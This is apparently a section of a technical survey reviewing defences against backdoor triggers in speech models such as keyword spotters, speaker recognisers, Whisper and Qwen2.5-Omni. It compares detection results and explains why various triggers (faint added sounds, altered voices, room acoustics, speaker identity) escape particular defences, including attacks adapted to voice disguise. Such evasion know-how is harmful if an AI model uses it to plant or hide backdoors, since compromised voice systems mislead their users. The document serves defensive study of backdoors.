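Neural Cleanse, which image researchers published in 2019, assumes that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut. A small patch is enough to turn any input into the target label, while every other label needs a much larger change. For each label $t$, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

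The mask has a value between 0 and 1 in each cell of the input, which sets how much of that cell the pattern replaces. The last term keeps the mask small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search gives a patch size $n_t$ for every label, and the defender checks whether one of them is unusually small:

$$A_t=\frac{|n_t-\text{median}(n)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{median}_j\,|n_j-\text{median}(n)|}$$

An anomaly index $A_t$ above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the median patch size is 100 cells, the median deviation from it is 10, and "go" needs only 40 cells. The index for "go" is then 60/14.8, or about 4.

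Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a convolutional keyword spotter. The anomaly index was 1.40 for their data-only attack and 1.59 for the version in which the attacker controls training, both too low for the defence to detect the attack. They don't report the index for a clean copy of the network, so readers can't tell how far these values are from normal.

Their trigger also fits the assumption poorly, because its ripples cover the whole spectrogram and no small mask can reproduce them. A short tone should be easier to find. It is added to the speech rather than replacing it, but this makes little difference where the tone is much louder than the speech in its frequency band. Zhang and colleagues claim that Neural Cleanse can expose older audible triggers, but don't test this. A trigger that changes the pitch, voice or rhythm has no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

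### Mixing in other speech

STRIP, also from 2019, assumes that a trigger determines the label even after the defender mixes the input with something else. The defender mixes a recording with $N$ clean ones, one at a time, and measures how undecided the model is:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\log p_{nk}$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$ for the $n$th mixture. If the model gives "stop" and "yes" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy $H$ is 0.69. If a trigger makes it give "go" a probability of 0.99 and one other word 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. A recording whose entropy stays low in every mixture is suspicious.

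This test suits added sounds, because mixing leaves them in place. When the defender mixes speech $x$ containing a trigger $\delta$ with other speech $x'$ in proportion $\alpha$, the result is

$$\alpha(x+\delta)+(1-\alpha)x'=\big[\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x'\big]+\alpha\delta$$

This is ordinary mixed speech plus a quieter copy of the same trigger. A voice transformation $S$ instead gives $\alpha S(x)+(1-\alpha)x'$, in which only one of the two voices has altered pitch or timbre.

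Wang and colleagues tested STRIP on seven backdoors in a speaker-recognition network. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen triggered recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. As expected, STRIP did better when the trigger was a tone or natural sound, reaching almost 100 per cent, than when it was an emotional way of speaking or the acoustics of a room, where it reached only about 76 per cent.

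STRIP also failed on the below-noise trigger, even though that trigger is an added sound. Zhang and colleagues found similar entropies for triggered and clean recordings. Judging by the formula, this may be because mixing makes an already faint trigger fainter and fills the gaps in the speech where it would stand out. Their paper mistakenly says that STRIP flags high entropy, but the distributions were too similar for STRIP to separate them whether it flagged high or low entropy.

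### Masking and amplification

Wang and colleagues tried two other image defences, NEO and SCALE-UP, on the same seven backdoors. Both did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 47 and 51 per cent for every trigger.

NEO assumes that the trigger occupies one small area. In the audio version, the defender replaces random 100 ms stretches of the recording with noise and checks whether the label changes. Wang and colleagues attribute NEO's failure to triggers that affect the whole recording, which no single mask can remove. This explanation fits voice or room transformations. Whether it fits an added sound depends on the sound's duration, which they don't give. A random 100 ms mask would also usually miss a short trigger in a recording that lasts several seconds.

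SCALE-UP assumes that multiplying the input values strengthens the trigger's influence. The defender amplifies the recording by factors of 1.2 to 2 and checks whether the predicted label stays unusually stable. Many speech systems first adjust every recording to a standard level, which cancels the amplification, so the model receives the same input each time. In a separate speaker-verification system without this adjustment, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98 per cent. The failure therefore comes from the adjustment rather than from a property of sound.

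### Grouping activations and pruning neurons

A defender with the training data can examine how the network represents it internally. Activation clustering, as Fortier and colleagues describe it, assumes that poisoned inputs activate features of both their original class and the target class. Among clips labelled "go", real examples and relabelled clips of other words should therefore form separate groups.

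The assumption is weaker for clean-label poisoning, because every poisoned clip contains the target word. Speech data also form natural groups, such as high and low voices or different microphones, so two clusters under one label do not prove poisoning. Transcription may not have a small set of labels in which to look for clusters.

Experiments with a person's own voice as the trigger suggest that the attacker's training method affects whether recordings form visible groups in the encoder's output. In *You Are the Trigger*, one version of the attack first trained Whisper to distinguish speakers and then planted the backdoor. In the two dimensions that captured most of the variation in the output, the target's recordings, cloned copies of the target's voice and other people's recordings formed separate groups. Another version skipped the speaker training and succeeded about as often (85 per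 cent of the time, compared with 84), but the groups overlapped. A simple classifier could still pick out the target in both models, though building it requires knowing whose voice to look for.

Zhang and colleagues suggest clustering the training clips by their MFCCs before training, because mislabelled clips should lie apart from correctly labelled ones. They also suggest a majority vote among models trained on different datasets, since an attacker would have to poison most of them. They test neither idea, and running several models would take a lot of computation for a device that listens all day. *Pmeta-TLA* proposes checking the training clips with pitch-estimation software, which might reveal raised pitch but not a changed rhythm.

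Pruning assumes that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger, like the trigger-detecting filters in the *BadNets* experiments. In Fine-Pruning, the defender removes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs and then trains the remaining network on clean data. The *Fine-Pruning* paper presents the method as effective.

Zhang and colleagues pruned a speaker-recognition network that contained their backdoor. No level of pruning produced a low attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy nearly intact. But they describe removing the most active neurons first, the reverse of the usual order, and they mention no training afterwards. If their description is accurate, the test is weak evidence against Fine-Pruning.

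### STEP

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published STEP, a detector for a defender who can send recordings to a finished model but sees only the labels it returns. The defender needs a set of clean recordings but no training data. STEP alters each incoming recording in two ways. It mixes in other speech to destroy the meaning, after which a triggered recording should still keep its label unusually often. It also applies acoustic distortion that preserves the meaning but should change a triggered recording's label unusually often. Wang and colleagues expect every trigger to produce an abnormal result in at least one of these tests.

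For the mixing test, the defender uses three proportions $\alpha_k$ and five randomly chosen clean recordings $x_n$ for each. They calculate how often the label changes:

$$b_k=\frac15\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathbf 1\big[f(\alpha_kx+(1-\alpha_k)x_n)\neq f(x)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For the distortion test, the defender applies 11 distortions, including noise, simulated reverberation, resampling, low-pass filtering and altered speed, and notes whether each one changes the label. Together, the two tests take 26 extra model runs per recording.

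The defender also takes these measurements on clean recordings and uses them to train two anomaly detectors, one for mixing and one for distortion. Each detector learns a boundary that leaves most of the clean recordings on one side. The defender scales both scores to lie between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$s=(1-\beta)\,s_{\text{distortion}}+\beta\,s_{\text{mixing}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mixing}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{distortion}}+1/\sigma^2_{\text{mixing}}}$$

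Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a score among clean recordings, so the score that varies less gets more weight. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for mixing and 0.2 for distortion, the mixing score gets a weight of 0.8. Finally, the defender chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms on clean recordings.

#### Results against seven attacks

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues poisoned 20 per cent of the training data for a network that recognises 251 speakers. The table gives AUROCs for STEP, STRIP and TeCo, an image defence that looks for abnormal stability under a series of corruptions. The last column gives STEP's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of clean recordings it flags equals the share of triggered recordings it misses.

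| Trigger | STRIP: AUROC (%) | TeCo: AUROC (%) | STEP: AUROC (%) | STEP: equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97 | 8.82 | 99.97 | 0.51 |
| Natural sound | 100.00 | 10.34 | 99.85 | 0.31 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97 | 85.36 | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Raised pitch with a pulse | 91.61 | 16.40 | 97.34 | 8.47 |
| Emotional delivery | 76.56 | 13.02 | 97.65 | 6.78 |
| JingleBack | 88.42 | 21.04 | 94.96 | 8.13 |
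| Room acoustics (TrojanRoom) | 76.23 | 4.77 | 95.67 | 7.53 |
| Average | 90.39 | 22.82 | 97.92 | 4.54 |

STEP's equal error rate averages 0.3 per cent for the three triggers that add a sound and 7.7 per cent for the other four. STRIP does just as well on added sounds, so STEP's advantage is in detecting altered speech.

The attacks tested in two rows may differ from the original attacks of the same name. The recordings were sampled at 16 kHz, so the "ultrasonic" trigger was probably an audible alias. Wang and colleagues also describe JingleBack as a convolution with a musical jingle, but the original attack used guitar effects.

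Even a low error rate can mean many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one recording in 1,000 contains a trigger, a detector with an error rate of 4.54 per cent would flag about 45 clean recordings for each triggered one, so only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real.

#### Is a trigger stable or fragile?

Wang and colleagues also tested the two halves of STEP separately, and they complemented each other as intended. Mixing alone detected the steady tone with an AUROC of 99.84 per cent but was close to chance for emotional delivery (56.61) and room acoustics (58.13). Distortion alone scored 94.37 per cent on emotional delivery, 94.04 per cent on room acoustics and 89.52 per cent on the tone.

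It is less certain that the distortion test works for the stated reason. The paper specifies a linear one-class support vector machine as the anomaly detector. If $f$ is a recording's list of measurements, this detector treats the recording as normal when

$$w\cdot f\ge\rho,\qquad w=\sum_i a_i f_i,\qquad a_i\ge0$$

where the $f_i$ are the measurements of the clean recordings and $\rho$ is the boundary. The measurements are counts or shares of changed labels, so neither they nor the weights $w$ can be negative. Each additional label change therefore makes a recording look more normal. A detector built exactly this way can flag only recordings whose labels change unusually *rarely*, which is the opposite of fragility.

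Wang and colleagues attribute TeCo's poor results to its corruptions disturbing clean speech more than the triggers, which also suggests that the triggers were stable. Reversing the score would turn the AUROC of 4.77 per cent into 95.23, but a defender without examples of the attack wouldn't know to reverse it. Perhaps Wang and colleagues transformed the measurements in a way they don't mention. Otherwise, their triggers may have been unusually stable under both treatments. If so, the detection results would still hold, but they wouldn't support the claim that triggers are fragile. Publishing how often labels changed for clean and triggered recordings would settle this.

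#### Keyword spotting, playback and adaptive attacks

On Speech Commands, with ten commands plus "silence" and "unknown", STEP had an average AUROC of 97.5 per cent and an equal error rate of 4.4 per cent when the network had the same design as in the main experiment. AUROC fell to 92.6 per cent with a convolutional network and 91.5 per cent with a recurrent one, and the equal error rate rose to 10.6 and 11.7 per cent. Most keyword-spotting attacks target these two kinds of network, on which a defender using the equal-error threshold would flag about one clean clip in nine. All the models were trained on heavily poisoned data. A backdoor learned from fewer poisoned clips might be harder to detect because it may influence the output less.

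Wang and colleagues also ran STEP on their 180 phone recordings of triggered speech played through a loudspeaker. It detected all that still activated the backdoor, which was 175 recordings according to their success rates. However, all 180 contained a trigger. If playback itself makes recordings look abnormal, STEP would also flag clean ones. Ruling this out would require testing clean speech played through the same loudspeaker.

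Wang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about STEP but leave experiments to future work. They argue that a trigger robust enough to survive distortion must affect the whole recording, and so would tend to dominate when that recording is mixed with other audio. Their own results weaken this argument, because triggers based on emotional delivery and room acoustics affect the whole recording, yet the mixing test hardly detected them. They also haven't extended STEP to transcription, where the defender would have to measure how much a whole sentence changes instead of comparing single labels.

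### Filtering, resampling and compression

A filter can disable a trigger only if it removes something the trigger depends on. Bartolini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a low-pass filter made ultrasonic triggers harmless. Such a filter should barely reduce the accuracy of a model that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, since the model can't use ultrasonic frequencies. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which low-pass filtering and resampling neutralised an optimised sound that triggered a backdoor in a transcription system.

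Filtering out frequencies within the range of speech can reduce a model's accuracy more than it weakens the backdoor. When Xiong and colleagues removed all frequencies above 3.4 kHz, one network's clean accuracy collapsed while their all-pass trigger kept working. A defender could avoid much of this loss by training the model on filtered speech. But the poisoned clips would go through the same filter, so the model could learn whatever remained of the trigger.

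Zhang and colleagues also tried wider median filters, of five, seven and nine samples, on their spoken-digit recogniser. Clean accuracy was 96.9 to 97.1 per cent and the attack success rate was 98.7 to 98.9 per cent, both almost the same as without a filter.

Judging by how they work, lossy compression and noise suppression should weaken some quiet or steady added sounds but not a change to the voice. How much they reduce clean accuracy would depend on whether the model had been trained on speech processed in the same way.

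### Voice activity detection

Bartolini and colleagues tried to protect Whisper from environmental triggers by removing everything that isn't speech. They turned down the recording's volume, cut the recording into chunks of 32 or 64 ms and used the detector Silero to estimate how likely each chunk was to contain speech. They then discarded chunks below a threshold, joined the rest and restored the volume. Turning the volume down first helps because it lowers Silero's estimates for other sounds but hardly changes them for speech.

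Bartolini and colleagues fine-tuned 25 poisoned models, five for each trigger, with 2 per cent of the training files poisoned. Filtering with Silero almost eliminated the attack when the trigger was a finger snap or the sound of a hydraulic lift. It was less effective against a car horn or a forklift alarm, especially when the sound came after speech or among background voices. In the worst case, with the horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90 to 60 per cent. Silero takes earlier chunks of audio into account, so they suspect that a long sentence makes it more likely to accept the sound that follows.

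Stronger filtering removed more triggers but also more speech. The word error rate on clean recordings rose from about 1 per cent without filtering to 4 per cent with the settings that Bartolini and colleagues recommend, and to 9.5 per cent in the worst case. They chose those settings after comparing them on the same attacks, so the trade-off could be worse for a new trigger. Filtering was fast enough for live use.

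Silence can be a harder trigger to remove than noise. Ye and colleagues tested two voice activity detectors, including Silero, against their padding trigger, and neither stopped the attack. Bartolini and colleagues object that the padding paper gives too little detail about the detectors' settings. Voice activity detectors keep or discard whole chunks of audio, so they also fail to remove triggers that alter the speech itself and added sounds that overlap the word.

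### Changing the speaker's voice

If a person's voice is the trigger, a defender can disguise it before transcription. *You Are the Trigger* tested two ways of doing this on Whisper-medium and on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio. The first, McAdams, shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. After this change, 3 to 13 per cent of the target speaker's recordings still triggered the backdoor. The second, which generates a new recording in a different voice, reduced the rate to below 1 per cent.

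Disguising the voice is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who prepared for it. When the attacker anticipated the disguise during training, the attack's success rate rose to between 53 and 99 per cent, depending on the method, the model and the person. The disguise also makes the voice useless for identifying speakers, and the experiments don't measure how it affects transcription accuracy.

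### Training again on clean speech

Defenders can fine-tune a model on clean data in the hope that the backdoor will fade. This isn't guaranteed, because clean recordings don't contain the trigger and so don't directly contradict the model's learned response to it. Any weakening of the backdoor may be only a side effect of changing the weights.

Fortier and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a speech language model whose encoder carried the emotion backdoor, which made the model describe any speaker as angry when the recording contained a typewriter click. They trained either the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers or all 24, using clean data from the original collection of acted emotions or from a different one. The table gives results on the original collection. The attack success rate can't be expected to reach zero, because even a clean model labels about 14 per cent of the recordings as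 angry.

| Fine-tuning | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 53.1 |
| Original data, 15 layers | 95.4 | 69.0 |
| Original data, all layers | 19.1 | 69.2 |
| New data, 15 layers | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| New data, all layers | 20.6 | 22.7 |

Training every layer on the original data nearly removed the backdoor and improved clean accuracy. Training only 15 layers on the same data left the backdoor almost intact, possibly because the clean data caused only small changes in those layers.

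The low success rates after training on new data are harder to interpret, because the model had also lost most of its ability to do the original task. Its accuracy on that task was close to the 17 per cent it would get by guessing among six emotions. On the new collection, accuracy was 45 per cent with 15 layers and 57 per cent with all of them, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained only on that data, and the click no longer made "angry" predictions noticeably more common. Someone who adapts a poisoned encoder to a new collection may therefore end up with a usable model and no working backdoor. Fortier and colleagues point out that the defender needs data they know to be clean.

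Speaker-activated backdoors survived fine-tuning in one model but not in another. *You Are the Trigger* tested this with recordings from the European Parliament and clips of celebrities, with and without the target speaker. The table shows how often each of two actors' voices activated the backdoor.

| Model and target | Before (%) | Parliament (%) | Celebrities without target (%) | Celebrities with target (%) |
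|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, actor A | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium, actor B | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, actor A | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, actor B | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning on every kind of clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium. In the Qwen model, only recordings of the target with correct transcripts removed it completely for both actors. Those recordings directly contradict the backdoor, but a defender would not normally know whose voice to include. The paper gives no word error rates after fine-tuning, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

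### Assumptions and types of trigger

The table compares each defence's assumption with three types of trigger. "Expected" means the result is predicted from how the defence works, and a dash means the experiments above give no result for that combination.

| Defence and assumption | Added sound | Altered or particular voice | Room acoustics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: a small patch produces the target label | Missed the below-noise trigger | Expected to fail | Expected to fail |
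| STRIP: the label survives mixing | Near-perfect for tones and natural sounds; missed the below-noise trigger | AUROC 77–92% | AUROC 76% |
| NEO: the trigger occupies one short stretch | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| SCALE-UP: amplification strengthens the trigger | Works only without volume normalisation | No better than guessing with normalisation | No better than guessing with normalisation |
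| Activation clustering: poisoned inputs form their own group | – | Groups visible or not, depending on the attacker's training | – |
| Pruning: separate neurons handle the trigger | Failed on the below-noise trigger, in a doubtful test | – | – |
| STEP: triggered inputs react abnormally to mixing or distortion | Equal error rate 0.1–0.5% | Equal error rate 7–8% | Equal error rate 8% |
| Low-pass filtering: the trigger lies outside the frequencies the model needs | Removes ultrasonic tones | Telephone band weakened a speaker-activated backdoor | Expected to fail |
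| Voice activity detection: the trigger isn't speech | Almost removes some sounds; others still succeed up to 60% of the time | Expected to fail | Expected to fail |
| Voice disguise: the trigger depends on the speaker's voice | – | Works unless the attacker prepared for it | – |
| Clean fine-tuning: further training erases the backdoor | Nearly removed a click when all layers were trained | Removed from Whisper; often survived in Qwen | – |
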